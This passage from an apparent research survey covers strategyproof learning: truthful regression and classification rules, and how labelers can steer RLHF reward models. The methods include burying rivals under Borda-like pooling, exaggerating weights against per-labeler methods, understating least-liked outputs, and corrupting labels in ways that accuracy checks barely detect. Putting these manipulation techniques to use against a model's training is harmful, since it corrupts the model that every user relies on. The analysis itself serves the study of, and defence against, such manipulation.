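where ⌈d/2⌉ is d/2 rounded up. It stays below 2 however many coefficients the model has.

| Coefficients (d) | Best price without a lottery, or with one if contributors mind squared error | Best price with a lottery if contributors mind absolute error |
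|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 11 | 1.83 |
| 50 | 51 | 1.96 |

The accuracy loss in the last column is also the lowest possible for a truthful rule. On the design in which predictions add up to zero, an accurate rule has to spread the unavoidable error over many people, so most predictions fall short of the true labels. Everyone with such a prediction has a reason to exaggerate. Huang and colleagues add up the conditions that prevent this exaggeration and show that, with a smaller loss, the ratio of total absolute error to t would grow without limit, which is impossible for an accurate rule.

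For losses proportional to some other power of the error, lotteries also beat d + 1, though the known improvements can be small. With ten coefficients, where d + 1 is 11, the guarantee is about 10.1 for cubed error and 8.5 for the fourth power. For powers above 1, the analyst draws two models independently, each matching d reports exactly, and publishes either their average or a model that overshoots one of them. Averaging improves accuracy, and the overshoots remove the incentive to lie. For squared error, however, the overshoots needed to keep contributors truthful cancel the entire accuracy gain.

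In practice, the analyst would need to know how contributors feel about errors of different sizes. Partial interpolation can reward lying if the analyst assumes contributors mind absolute error but they mind squared error. The leverage-weighted rule doesn't have this weakness. The lotteries also assume that the analyst permits every combination of coefficients, and it is an open question whether similar guarantees hold for restricted models.

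### Worst cases and ordinary data

In the original three-person example, the leverage-weighted rule fits the same line as least absolute deviations. Its squared error is 2.25, compared with 1.5 for least squares, so the ratio of the two errors is also 1.5. This is half the worst-case limit of 3. With these three features, the ratio would be 1.5 for any labels that don't lie on a line.

Partial interpolation does not reduce the expected error in this example. It draws Ana and Cleo with probability 5/12 each and Ben with probability 1/6. The squared error is 1.8 for Ana or Cleo and 4.5 for Ben, so the expected error is again 2.25.

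Researchers can judge rules on typical data by averaging over a probability distribution. *The k-Facility Location Problem Via Optimal Transport* (2024) defines a Bayesian approximation ratio, the rule's expected loss divided by the expected loss of the best solution. By this measure, the median can give up very little accuracy. With 100 contributors and normally distributed values, its total squared error on the contributors' own values is only about 0.6 percent higher than the sample mean's. The difference is much larger when estimating the population mean. Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016) note in *Truthful Univariate Estimators* that the median's squared error for that task, also with normally distributed values, is about π/2, or 1.57, times the sample mean's.

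For regression with normal errors, standard large-sample theory implies that least absolute deviations with ten coefficients and 1,000 contributors also has a squared error about 0.6 percent above the minimum, provided that no contributor has unusually high leverage. In the worst case, the best deterministic truthful rule for such a model has a squared error 11 times the minimum.

The lotteries don't benefit from ordinary data in the same way. The mixture of mean and random report has an expected ratio of 1.5 on every data set, and partial interpolation's ratio is usually the same on every data set too. On the values 2, 4 and 9, the mixture's expected squared error is 39, while the median's is 29. An analyst who expects well-behaved data is probably better off with the median, even though the mixture has the better guarantee.

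The median does worse on skewed data, and collecting more data doesn't help. If slightly more than half of a population is at 0 and the rest is at 1, the median of a large sample is usually 0 while the population mean is almost ½, a squared error of nearly ¼. Caragiannis and colleagues show that when all values lie between 0 and 1, the best truthful rules reduce the worst squared error in large samples to 1/16. Hossain and Shah describe one such rule, which spaces the phantoms evenly from 0 to 1. This rule publishes exactly the mean when m + 1 contributors are at 0 and m are at 1, the data that double the median's error.

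However, evenly spaced phantoms look very inaccurate by the worst-case ratio. Suppose 99 contributors have a value of 1 and one has a value of 0.99. The rule publishes 0.99, which is within 0.01 of every contributor's value, but its squared error is 100 times the mean's.

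## What changes when each contributor supplies many examples, or the model is a classifier?

Suppose Dana and Eli score web pages, and the analyst publishes one number as the score for every page. Dana's true scores for three pages are 1, 1 and 0, and Eli's for two other pages are 0 and 0. Each wants the published number to have the smallest average error on their own pages. The analyst publishes the median of all five scores because it minimizes the total absolute error. If both report truthfully, the median is 0 and Dana's average error is 2/3. If Dana instead reports 1, 1 and 1, the median becomes 1 and Dana's average error falls to 1/3.

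With one label per contributor, minimising absolute error gives contributors no reason to lie, because a false label can only move the prediction away from their true one. Dana's lie still does this on the third page, where the error rises from 0 to 1. But the errors on Dana's other two pages fall from 1 to 0, so Dana's total error falls from 2 to 1. Three separate people with these scores would not agree to the lie, because it would increase the third person's error.

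### Fitting each contributor's data first

Dekel and colleagues remove this incentive with a rule they call project-and-fit:

1. For each contributor, find the permitted model with the smallest total absolute error on that contributor's labels.
2. Replace the contributor's labels with that model's predictions.
3. Pool the new labels and choose the model with the smallest total absolute error on them.

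Dana's best number is 1 and Eli's is 0, so the new labels are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their median is 1. Honest reporting now gives Dana the same result that the lie would have. The total error on the true scores is 3, compared with 2 for the pooled median.

When the model is a single number, the rule is group-strategyproof, and its total absolute error is at most three times the minimum. The ratios for one label per contributor were for squared error. The published number is the median of the new labels, so at least half of them are at or above it. Each new label is the median of its contributor's true labels, so at least half of those true labels are at or above the new label. So at least a quarter of all the true labels are at or above the published number, and by the same reasoning at least a quarter are at or below it.

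Suppose there are N labels and the best number is higher than the published one by d. The published number has at most d more error than the best number on each of at most three-quarters of the labels, and d less error on each of at least a quarter. Apart from an amount of error that both share, the published number's total error is at most ¾Nd and the best number's is at least ¼Nd, so the ratio of their total errors is at most 3.

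The same guarantee holds for lines through the origin with one feature, y = ax. The error |ax − y| equals |x| times |a − y/x|, so choosing the slope is like choosing a single number, with each ratio y/x weighted by |x|.

The rule is no longer truthful for lines with an intercept. Suppose one contributor has labels of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 4, and another has 1 at x = 1 and 0 at x = 2. A line can fit either pair exactly, so the first two steps change nothing. The pooled fit is y = x/4, which gives the second contributor an average error of 5/8. If this contributor reports 1 at both points, the fit becomes y = 1 and their average error falls to 1/2.

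Dekel and colleagues conjecture that when a linear model has two or more coefficients and everyone holds at least three examples, the only truthful rules that can produce every model are dictatorships, which always follow the same contributor. A dictatorship can be arbitrarily inaccurate, because a model that fits one person's examples perfectly may fit everyone else's badly. Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee of d + 1 for models with d coefficients, but it doesn't apply here because it assumes one private label per contributor.

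### Choosing between two classifiers

A classifier sorts items into categories, and its error for a contributor is the share of items it labels differently from that contributor. If 1 means "allow" and 0 means "block", Dana and Eli's case becomes the simplest problem in *Algorithms for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein, 2012), where the analyst must give every item the same label. The best fit to the pooled labels is the majority label. Choosing it gives no one a reason to lie when each contributor has one item, but Dana has more than one, and her lie works here too.

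Their example is a committee of teaching assistants that decides whether to strike. Each member reports how many assistants in their department are for and against. If 60 percent of the economics department opposes the strike, its representative serves that majority best by reporting that everyone opposes it.

The truthful alternative, projected majority, is another name for project-and-fit. It counts all of a contributor's items as votes for the label that the contributor gives most often, however narrow the majority. Suppose 21 raters judge the same 101 pages of a website, and a platform must allow or block the whole site. Eleven raters would allow 51 pages and block 50, and the other ten would block all 101. Blocking the site contradicts 561 labels, and allowing it contradicts 1,560. Projected majority allows the site because eleven of the 21 raters would allow most pages, so its error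 is 2.78 times the minimum.

No deterministic truthful rule can guarantee a ratio below 3. If one rater would allow all 101 pages of a site and another would block them all, the rule must either allow or block the site. If it allows the site, it must also do so when the first rater would allow only 51 pages, since otherwise that rater could gain by claiming to allow all 101. In that second case, allowing the site contradicts 151 labels and blocking it contradicts only 51, a ratio of 2.96, which approaches 3 as the number of pages grows. If the rule blocks the site in the first case, the same argument works with the second rater.

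Meir and colleagues do better with a lottery. They add up the items of the contributors who favour each label, then choose a label with probability proportional to the square of its total. This guarantees an expected error of at most twice the minimum, and no truthful lottery can guarantee less. Squaring matters when almost everyone agrees. If only one of the 21 raters narrowly favours allowing the site and the rest would block every page, following a random rater allows it with probability 1/21, while the squared lottery allows it with probability 1/401.

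| Rule | Error ratio when 11 of 21 narrowly favour allowing | Error ratio when 1 of 21 narrowly favours allowing |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled majority, honest labels | 1 | 1 |
| Projected majority | 2.78 | 1 |
| Random rater | 1.93 | 2.89 |
| Squared lottery | 1.97 | 1.10 |

An analyst who pools the labels should not expect the result in the first row, because under pooling each rater does best by giving every page the label they want for the whole site. If they all do this, the pooled majority is the same as the projected majority, so the pooled fit also has an error of 2.78. The truthful rule gives honest raters as much influence as strategic ones and lets the analyst see the true labels.

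### More than two classifiers

For classifiers that have to distinguish between items, as most do, Meir and colleagues assume shared inputs, meaning all contributors care equally about the same items and disagree only about the labels. In their example, a company trains a spam filter by asking its managers to label the last 1,000 emails sent to all employees. The head of research thinks about 90 percent of the sales department's emails are useless, but labels every email from that department as spam. The head of sales expects this and does the opposite.

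For some sets of permitted classifiers, the worst-case error ratio of deterministic truthful rules grows at least in proportion to the number of contributors, n. Without shared inputs, it can grow with the total number of examples. The reason is the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. Under this theorem, when there are at least three options and voters may rank them in any order, every truthful deterministic rule that lets every option win is a dictatorship. Three classifiers on nine items are enough to cause the problem. Balkanski and Zhu (2024), in *Strategyproof Learning with Advice*, construct them so that a contributor's labels can produce any of the six possible rankings.

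Random dictatorship with equal odds avoids this growth. The analyst draws one contributor and uses the permitted classifier that best fits that contributor's labels. The expected error is at most 3 − 2/n times the minimum, whatever classifiers the analyst permits. To see why, let dᵢ be the number of items on which the best overall classifier disagrees with contributor i, and suppose the analyst draws i.

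1. The classifier that fits i best disagrees with i on at most dᵢ items, because the best overall classifier was also available.
2. Contributors i and j disagree with each other on at most dᵢ + dⱼ items, since any item they dispute is one on which the best overall classifier contradicts one of them.
3. The classifier that fits i best therefore disagrees with j on at most 2dᵢ + dⱼ items.

Adding these limits over all contributors and averaging over the draw gives a ratio of 3 − 2/n. If, for each contributor, some permitted classifier fits their labels perfectly, the disagreement in step 1 is zero and the ratio falls to 2 − 2/n. A fixed dictator guarantees only 2n − 1, because the best overall classifier's errors might all be on that one person's examples.

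*Tight bounds for strategyproof classification* (Meir, Almagor and colleagues, 2011) proves that no truthful rule can guarantee an approximation ratio below 3 − 2/n for every set of classifiers. The proof shows that in the hardest cases a truthful rule has to pick a dictator by a fixed lottery.

A ratio near 3 is useful only when some classifier satisfies almost everyone. Meir and colleagues say that such guarantees are not very useful once the best classifier's error exceeds about 5–10 percent. If the best classifier contradicts 20 percent of the labels, the guarantee allows the chosen one to contradict almost 60 percent, while tossing a coin for each item would contradict only half on average. The ratio is also an average over random draws, so an unlucky draw can give everyone the classifier of the contributor who disagrees most with the others.

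### Using a prediction from outside the reports

The analyst may already have a rough prediction of the right answer. Zara's warehouses, for instance, could estimate demand without asking store managers. Balkanski and Zhu add such a prediction to project-and-fit. When the model is a single number, the analyst replaces each contributor's labels with their median, adds extra copies of the predicted number, and takes the median of all these values. Contributors can't change the copies, just as they can't change Moulin's phantoms, so honesty remains the best strategy.

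The number of copies is (2 − γ)/(2 + γ) times the number of real labels, where γ is a parameter between 0 and 2. The total absolute error is at most (1 + γ) times the minimum if the prediction is exactly right, and at most (1 + 4/γ) times the minimum no matter how wrong it is.

| γ | Copies per real label | Error ratio, correct prediction | Error ratio, any prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
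| 1 | 0.33 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 41 |

With γ = 2 the rule ignores the prediction and is the same as project-and-fit. Balkanski and Zhu prove that no deterministic truthful rule offers a better trade-off when the permitted numbers have a large enough upper limit. A slightly wrong prediction does little harm. If the prediction misses the best number by half of that number's average error, the ratio rises by at most 0.5 above its value for a correct prediction.

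The rule also works for choosing between two classifiers. With γ = 1, a correct prediction that the platform should block the website adds 707 votes to the 1,010 from the ten raters who oppose it, enough to outvote the other eleven raters' 1,111. But suppose only eight raters narrowly favour allowing the site, the other thirteen would block every page, and the prediction wrongly favours allowing it. Allowing the site then wins by 1,515 votes to 1,313 and produces 4.2 times the minimum error. A lottery improves the trade-off to 1 + γ and 1 + 1/γ, for γ up to 1.

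Predictions help much less with three or more classifiers. For some sets of classifiers, if a deterministic truthful rule uses a correct prediction to keep its error ratio from growing in proportion to n, its ratio is unbounded when the prediction is wrong. A lottery with a ratio below 3 − 2/n when the prediction is correct can have a ratio that grows with n when the prediction is wrong.

The prediction also has to be independent of what the contributors report. If it comes from last year's model, and the same people labelled that model's data, they had a reason to lie last year to influence this year's prediction.

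### Annotators who label hundreds of items

Annotators typically label only a sample of items, but they may care about how the model handles every item it is used on. No rule that uses only the sample can then be exactly strategyproof. For example, a rater who wants most of a website's pages blocked might by chance receive only pages they would allow. Honest labels would favour allowing the pages this rater wants blocked, so the rater would gain by lying even if nobody else took part.

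Larger samples reduce what a contributor can gain by misreporting, so a truthful rule becomes ε-strategyproof with high probability, meaning that no contributor can gain more than ε by lying. For two classifiers and 21 raters, the sampling bound that Meir and colleagues use implies that if each rater labels about 1,350 examples, there is a 95 percent probability that every rater's possible gain is below 10 percentage points of error. With 300 labels each, the limit is about 21 points. These figures are cautious because a rater gains only if the sample reverses their overall preference between the classifiers, and a large reversal is unlikely.

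Under random dictatorship, this kind of misreporting can even help. A contributor who knows which classifier they want can label the sample as that classifier would, and the analyst then recovers that classifier more reliably than from honest labels on an unrepresentative sample. Meir and colleagues find that if every contributor does this, the number of labels needed from each no longer depends on how many contributors there are.

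Annotators don't all have to label the same items, as long as each gets a random sample from a pool that matters to everyone in the same way. A doctor who cares mainly about a model's medical answers breaks this assumption. If the analyst randomly selects the doctor's labels to train the classifier and weights all items equally, the doctor can gain by mislabelling non-medical items so that the classifier does better on medicine.

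The lottery also wastes data. If 21 annotators label 300 items each, random dictatorship trains the classifier on one annotator's 300 labels and discards the other 6,000. Those 300 may be enough for a simple filter, but a model with many parameters would probably fit them poorly. Pooling all 6,300 labels would provide far more data, but would again let an annotator gain by mislabelling some items to change the model's answers on others.

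## Can labelers steer a model tuned on preference comparisons?

Preference tuning also normally pools all the labelers' data to train one reward model and one policy. The reward model's input is a prompt and an answer, without the labeler's identity, so it gives a single score to an answer that some labelers like and others dislike.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, compare preference tuning to an election. The answers are the candidates, and each comparison is a vote for one over another. The analogy is inexact because each labeler judges only a few of the possible pairs, the reward model also scores answers that nobody has compared, and the result is a policy that gives some answers more often than others rather than a single winner. Still, An and Du note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) that preference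 tuning acts as a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

### Pooling as a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks the answers to a prompt in the same order as a Borda count. In a Borda count, voters rank all the candidates, and a candidate gets one point from each voter for every rival that the voter ranks lower.

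The proof uses a property of the best fit that *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. For every answer, the average win rate that the fitted rewards predict equals the average win rate in the data. If an answer won more often than predicted, raising its reward would improve the fit. Against the same rivals, a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate, so the answers that win more often must have the higher rewards.

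The theorem assumes that data is unlimited, every pair of answers is compared equally often, and each answer has a separate reward. Real reward models are neural networks that learn from a few comparisons per prompt, so they probably follow the Borda order only roughly.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. With two points for each first place and one for each second, red wins with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, although three of the five prefer blue to red. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all their pairwise choices would predict that red beats blue 58 percent of the time, when the true figure is 40 percent.

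Now suppose two of blue's supporters claim to prefer green to red. Red falls to 5 points, green rises to 4, and blue wins with 6. They still answer honestly whenever blue is an option. Changing their choice between two other colours is enough, so they don't need to exaggerate how strongly they feel.

Labelers with strong minority preferences have a particular reason to misreport them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information matters enormously to low-income users, but an honest vote shows which answer a student prefers without showing how much it matters to them. A low-income student could gain some influence by ranking the most popular rival answer below answers the student considers worse. The paper infers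 this incentive from known results about Borda elections and doesn't test whether labelers act on it.

### Exaggerating to a method that tracks each labeler

Some newer methods estimate a reward function from each labeler's data separately, then combine the estimates. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labelers can manipulate two of these methods. In their model, every output has numerical features, and a labeler's reward for an output is a weighted sum of those features, using that labeler's own weights. Labelers can't choose which pairs they judge, but they can answer as though they had different weights.

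Suppose the two features measure detail and caution. Fay cares only about detail (weights (1, 0)), and Gus cares only about caution (weights (0, 1)). Output A has the features (1/2, 1/2), and output B has (3/4, 0). The first method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, chooses the policy with the highest average reward, using conservative estimates where data are scarce. The example assumes enough data to estimate everyone's reported weights exactly.

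| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Fay's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Gus's true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| Average if both are honest | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Fay's reward according to the false weights (1, −1) | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average if Fay reports the false weights | 1/4 | 3/8 |

If both are honest, the method chooses A and Fay gets 1/2. If Fay pretends to dislike caution, it chooses B and Fay gets 3/4, but the true average falls from 1/2 to 3/8. Fay doesn't need to know Gus's weights precisely, since any second weight below −1/2 has the same effect.

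Fay's false answers would look ordinary. Under the Bradley–Terry model, Fay picks B over A in about 56 of 100 comparisons when honest and about 68 when lying. The same lie would work on a pooled reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons from Fay and Gus. Gus picks B about 38 percent of the time, so Fay's lie raises B's overall share from 47 to 53 percent.

The second method, MaxMin-RLHF, maximizes the reward of the labeler who does worst. Suppose Gus instead has the weights (1/2, 1/2), so that A is worth 1/2 to Gus and B is worth 3/8. With honest reports, the lowest reward is 1/2 under A and 3/8 under B, so the method chooses A. If Fay again reports (1, −1), A appears to give Fay nothing, so the method switches to B, which raises Fay's true reward from 1/2 to 3/4.

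The max-min example assumes that the policy must always give the same output. If the policy can instead randomize between A and B, the report (1, −1) leads it to choose B four times out of seven, and Fay gets 9/14, or about 0.64. Fay can still get the full 3/4 by reporting (1/2, −1), which makes even B look like a poor result for Fay, so the policy always chooses B.

### One labeler against everyone else

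Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which a single labeler exaggerates on a feature that nobody cares about and thereby destroys almost all the welfare that Pessimistic Social Welfare could have produced.

Suppose ten labelers care only about detail and an eleventh, Fay, cares only about humour, each with a weight of 1. The method accepts weight vectors of length up to 10. Output A scores almost 1 for detail and 0 for everything else. Output B scores 0 for detail, 0.01 for humour and almost 1 for bullet points, which no labeler cares about. If everyone reports honestly, the method chooses A, which gives the ten labelers a total reward of about 10 and Fay a reward of 0.

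Fay then claims to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 10. The scores in the construction make B's reported total slightly higher than A's, so the method chooses B. Fay gains 0.01, while everyone else loses all the value they would have got from A.

The paper defines social welfare as the average of the labelers' utilities, but the proof in its appendix uses their sum. In this example the sum falls from about 10 to 0.01, while the average falls from about 0.91 to 0.001. Either way, about 99.9 percent is lost. The absolute loss stated in the paper, close to the largest possible weight times the largest possible feature, holds only for the sum. With fixed limits on weights and features, the loss in average utility in this construction shrinks as the number of labelers grows.

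The construction also works only if everyone else's preferences are mild compared with the strongest the method accepts. If the other ten each had a weight of 2 on detail, A's total would be about 20, and Fay's maximum of 10 could not outweigh it.

A pooled reward model would limit Fay's influence more tightly. When honest, Fay picks B about half the time because the difference between the outputs is so small. When lying, Fay picks B practically every time. If all eleven labelers contribute equal numbers of comparisons, the lie raises B's overall share from 29 to 34 percent, and A still wins. A method that estimates each labeler's strength of preference separately would infer an enormous preference from Fay's consistency. It would infer the same from a careful labeler who always picked the output they liked slightly more, without meaning to exaggerate.

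### Understating the least-liked output

Contributors can have much more direct control than labelers do. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies groups that share one tuned model, such as the departments of a company or hospitals in the same city. Each group gives the provider a complete reward model. The provider then tunes the shared model to maximise the groups' total expected reward, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

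Without payments, Sun and colleagues prove, a group can always gain by understating its value for the output it likes least, whatever the other groups report. The theorem has several conditions:

- Rewards can't be negative, and each group scales its own so that the highest is 1 or so that they all add up to 1. In the second case the group also has to overstate its favourite output by the same amount.
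- The tuned model still gives every output some probability.
- The group likes some outputs more than others, and its value for the least-liked one is above zero, which leaves room to understate it.

The reason is easiest to see with the usual penalty in RLHF, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The tuned model then gives output x a probability proportional to

p₀(x) · exp(Σ wᵢrᵢ(x) / λ),

where p₀(x) is its starting probability, wᵢ is the size of group i, rᵢ(x) is the reward that group i reports, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Lowering the reported reward for one output reduces its probability and raises all the others by the same factor. If that output is the group's least favourite, the group's expected reward must rise.

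For example, suppose a model can give a brief, a balanced or a detailed answer, and starts out equally likely to give each. Surgery values these answers at 1, 0.6 and 0.2, and Radiology values them at 0.2, 0.6 and 1. Each department has a weight of 1, and λ is 0.5.

| Reports | Brief | Balanced | Detailed | Surgery's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.60 |
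| Surgery reports 0 for detailed | 37% | 37% | 25% | 0.65 |
| Surgery also reports 0 for balanced | 51% | 15% | 34% | 0.67 |
| Radiology does the same in reverse | 47% | 6% | 47% | 0.60 |

Once Surgery has made detailed answers less likely, the model's average answer is better for Surgery than a balanced one, so Surgery gains by also understating how much it values balanced answers. If Radiology retaliates, both departments end up where they started, except that the model almost never gives the balanced answer both found acceptable.

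A second theorem covers groups whose lowest value is already zero. Under the Kullback–Leibler penalty, such a group can gain by overstating an output that is better for it than the tuned model's average, or by understating one that is worse. If the highest reward has to be 1, this works for any output whose true value lies strictly between 0 and 1. A group that rates every output either 0 or 1 therefore can't exaggerate in this way. If rewards must add up to 1, the theorem needs extra conditions for some outputs. Sun and colleagues argue that suitable outputs are very likely to exist, but they don't prove that every group has one.

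In a simulation, two groups shared a model based on Llama-2 7B, one wanting harmless answers and the other humorous ones. A group could gain by overstating its size or by moving its reported rewards further from the other group's. Adding payments removed this gain.

### What a labeler needs to know and control

Burying a rival, as blue's supporters did, requires knowing roughly how others will vote. Suppose the other two voters actually rank green first, then red, then blue. With honest votes, blue wins with 6 points to red's 5 and green's 4. If two of blue's supporters put green above red, green ties with blue. If all three do, green wins, which is their worst result. Understating a least-liked output is safer under the rule that Sun and colleagues study, because the policy spreads probability over several outputs and the lie shifts some of it to ones the group prefers.

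The labeler also needs to know the developer's voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. This produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. In the colour example, blue would then win with honest votes, so its supporters would have no reason to lie. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, identify a case in which labelers gain nothing by lying under pooled RLHF. In that case, each vote records only which answer the labeler prefers, and the model chooses answers in proportion to their vote shares.

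Votes are binary, so a labeler needs many similar comparisons to exaggerate a preference, and developers normally decide which comparisons each labeler gets. The bullet-point lie, for instance, needs pairs in which only one answer has bullet points. The labeler may also never see the outputs that matter most to them. They would have to guess which features the reward model will learn from the pairs they do see, and hope that what it learns generalizes to other outputs.

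How pairs are assigned can also give some labelers more influence than others. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, warns that the effective Borda score depends on who annotates which pairs and on which kinds of answers the developer samples. In the extreme case, where only one person labels each pair, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that RLHF follows the pairwise majority. But that majority is a single labeler, who can reverse it with one lie. If five people vote on each pair and four of them each prefer A with probability 80 percent, the fifth person's vote decides the result only about 15 percent of the time.

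In a large pooled dataset, one person's influence is usually tiny. If 1,000 labelers judge the same pairs equally often, each can change the vote share on a pair by at most 0.1 percentage points. If the two answers are otherwise tied, this changes the difference in their rewards by about 0.004. Halpern and colleagues warn that tuning can magnify small differences when the penalty for moving away from the starting model is weak. But even if tuning magnified this difference tenfold, the chance of the model giving an answer would rise only from 50 percent to about 51 percent.

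Larger groups of labelers could influence the model more. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had to corrupt between a sixth and a third of the labels to halve the reward signal in experiments on models with up to 2 billion parameters. Labelers who want to steer the model on a single subject might need to corrupt far fewer labels, because they only have to change the comparisons that affect that subject. The developer might not notice the corruption, since the standard accuracy measure barely changed in Wu's tests.

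## Do real contributors misreport, and how far does it move the model?

At Zara, only the managers knew how much stock they wanted, so nobody could measure how far they exaggerated. Researchers can measure exaggeration in a laboratory because they assign the true values. Perote and colleagues assigned true values to 96 undergraduates at the University of Valencia, and compared least squares with the resistant line, which gives contributors no reason to lie.

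The students played 48 rounds of an imaginary tax problem in fixed groups of eight. In each round, the eight incomes were the even numbers from 2 to 16, which rotated among the students. The computer gave each student a private "contribution", equal to their income plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2. Each student reported a contribution between 0 and 24, and the computer fitted a line to the eight reports. A student earned 5 units minus the distance between their true contribution and the line's prediction for them, or nothing if the distance was more than 5. Ten units were worth a euro. The computer used least squares for half the students and the resistant line for the other half, with the same noise in both halves.

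| | Least squares | Resistant line |
|---|---|---|
| Average misreport | 2.79 | 1.32 |
| Average misreport at income 2 | 1.92 | 1.29 |
| Average misreport at income 16 | 4.23 | 1.48 |
| Fitted slope (true value 1) | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Fitted intercept (true value 0) | 1.45 | −0.10 |
| Average earnings per round | 2.91 | 3.26 |

These figures measure the size of the misreports, not the share of students who misreported. The 1.32 under the resistant line probably reflects confusion and experimentation more than strategy, because students with the two middle incomes, 8 and 10, misreported by about as much as everyone else even though the resistant line ignores their labels. The extra 1.5 units of misreporting under least squares are a better measure of how much students responded to the incentive.

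The students could have profited from much larger misreports. For a student in the middle of the range, least squares moves the prediction by only about 13 percent of any change in the report. If the other seven were honest, the most profitable misreport would have averaged between 6 and 7 units at incomes 8 and 10, but the students' misreports averaged 2.8 and 2.5. The instructions for least squares included two worked examples in which a student earned more by misreporting. In one, a false report raised the payoff from 0.7 to 3.9. The experiment therefore measures how people behave after being shown that misreporting can raise their payoff, which many real contributors would have to work out for themselves.

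The misreports didn't cancel out. Least squares predicted an average contribution of 14.3 at an income of 16, where the true average was 16. The limits on reports may explain part of this, because a student whose contribution was 16 could underreport it by up to 16 units but overreport it by at most 8.

With honest reports, students should have earned about 3.6 units a round under least squares. Misreporting reduced that by about 0.7 units, and the resistant line recovered about half of the loss. The evidence on earnings is weaker than the evidence on misreports. A gap of 0.35 units a round comes to 1.68 euros over 48 rounds, but the average payments, 17.03 and 17.36 euros, differed by only 33 cents. Perote and colleagues make a more modest claim in the journal version's abstract, that students "never earn less" under the resistant line.

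### When everyone exaggerates

Limits on reports also stop contributors from endlessly exaggerating in response to each other, as the contributors at 2 and 9 could when the analyst published the mean. Hossain and Shah prove that with such limits an equilibrium exists, meaning a set of reports where no contributor can gain by changing only their own report. The theorem covers least squares and any other rule that minimises the sum of the errors raised to a power above 1, with or without a convex penalty on the model.

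In equilibrium, each contributor either gets exactly the prediction they want, wants a higher one but already reports the maximum, or wants a lower one but already reports the minimum.

Suppose three contributors have true values of 2, 4 and 9, and reports must lie between 0 and 10. The contributor at 2 reports 0, the contributor at 9 reports 10, and the contributor at 4 reports 2. The mean is 4, the same as the median of the true values. If the upper limit is 21 instead, the contributors at 2 and 4 both report 0, the contributor at 9 reports 21, and the mean is 7. Its total squared error from the true values is 38, against 29 for the median and a minimum of 26. In this example, the analyst's choice of limits determines which contributor's true value the mean is closest to.

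Several sets of reports can be equilibria, but they all produce the same predictions. For least squares the proof is short:

1. Suppose two equilibria give different predictions, and take a contributor whose prediction is higher in the first. Either the first prediction is above their true label, so they report the minimum in the first equilibrium, or the second prediction is below it, so they report the maximum in the second.
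2. Either way, their report is no higher in the first equilibrium than in the second. Reports and predictions never move in the same direction, so if we multiply each contributor's change in report by their change in prediction, the products add up to zero or less.
3. Under least squares, those products always add up to the sum of the squared changes in the predictions. That sum is positive unless the predictions are identical.

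Hossain and Shah also prove that some truthful rule would choose the equilibrium line if given the honest labels. If one contributor's report rises from the minimum to the maximum while the others keep adjusting theirs, that contributor's prediction takes every value between two limits. In equilibrium, the prediction is the median of the contributor's true label and those two limits, as it would be under any truthful regression rule. When the analyst publishes the mean, the corresponding truthful rule is the generalised median with evenly spaced phantoms.

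The least-squares equilibrium can be more accurate than least absolute deviations, a standard truthful rule. Ana, Ben and Cleo have features 0, 1 and 2 and true labels 0, 0 and 3. If reports must lie between 0 and 3, Ana reports 0.6, Ben 0 and Cleo 3, and least squares fits y = 1.2x. The squared error against the true labels is 1.8, compared with 1.5 for least squares with honest reports and 2.25 for least absolute deviations. If reports can range from −10 to 10, the equilibrium is y = 1.5x, the same line as least absolute deviations.

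In the worst case, the equilibrium is much less accurate than honest least squares. For a single number, the ratio of their squared errors can grow in proportion to the number of contributors, even if only one of them is strategic. In the earlier example of 99 contributors at 1 and one at 0.99, the last one can report 0 and pull the mean down to 0.99, which again gives 100 times the minimum error. For lines, the ratio has no upper limit. In one example, two people sit close together near the middle of the range and pull the line in opposite directions. If they are 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, they both get perfect predictions, and the squared error is 101 times the minimum. The ratio is this large because honest least squares fits those data almost perfectly, and the two people at the ends are each off by only about 0.05.

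Simulations on real housing data give a better idea of ordinary cases. Hossain and Shah treated each of about 2,000 California house-price records as a contributor who wanted an accurate prediction. The total squared error rose by 27 percent when 10 percent of contributors were strategic and doubled when all were. The effect was smaller in a second dataset of about 400 properties. There, when few contributors were strategic, least squares did better than least absolute deviations even after those contributors had manipulated the least squares model.

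The housing figures come from simulated misreports and probably overstate what people would do. Each simulated contributor responded perfectly to everyone else's reports until nobody could gain, whereas the students in Valencia never saw the others' reports. A line can normally pass exactly through only two of eight scattered points, so in a full equilibrium at least six of the eight students would have reported either 0 or 24. But the students' average misreport under least squares fell over the session, from about 3.5 to between 2.5 and 3.

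### Paid workers and ordinary users

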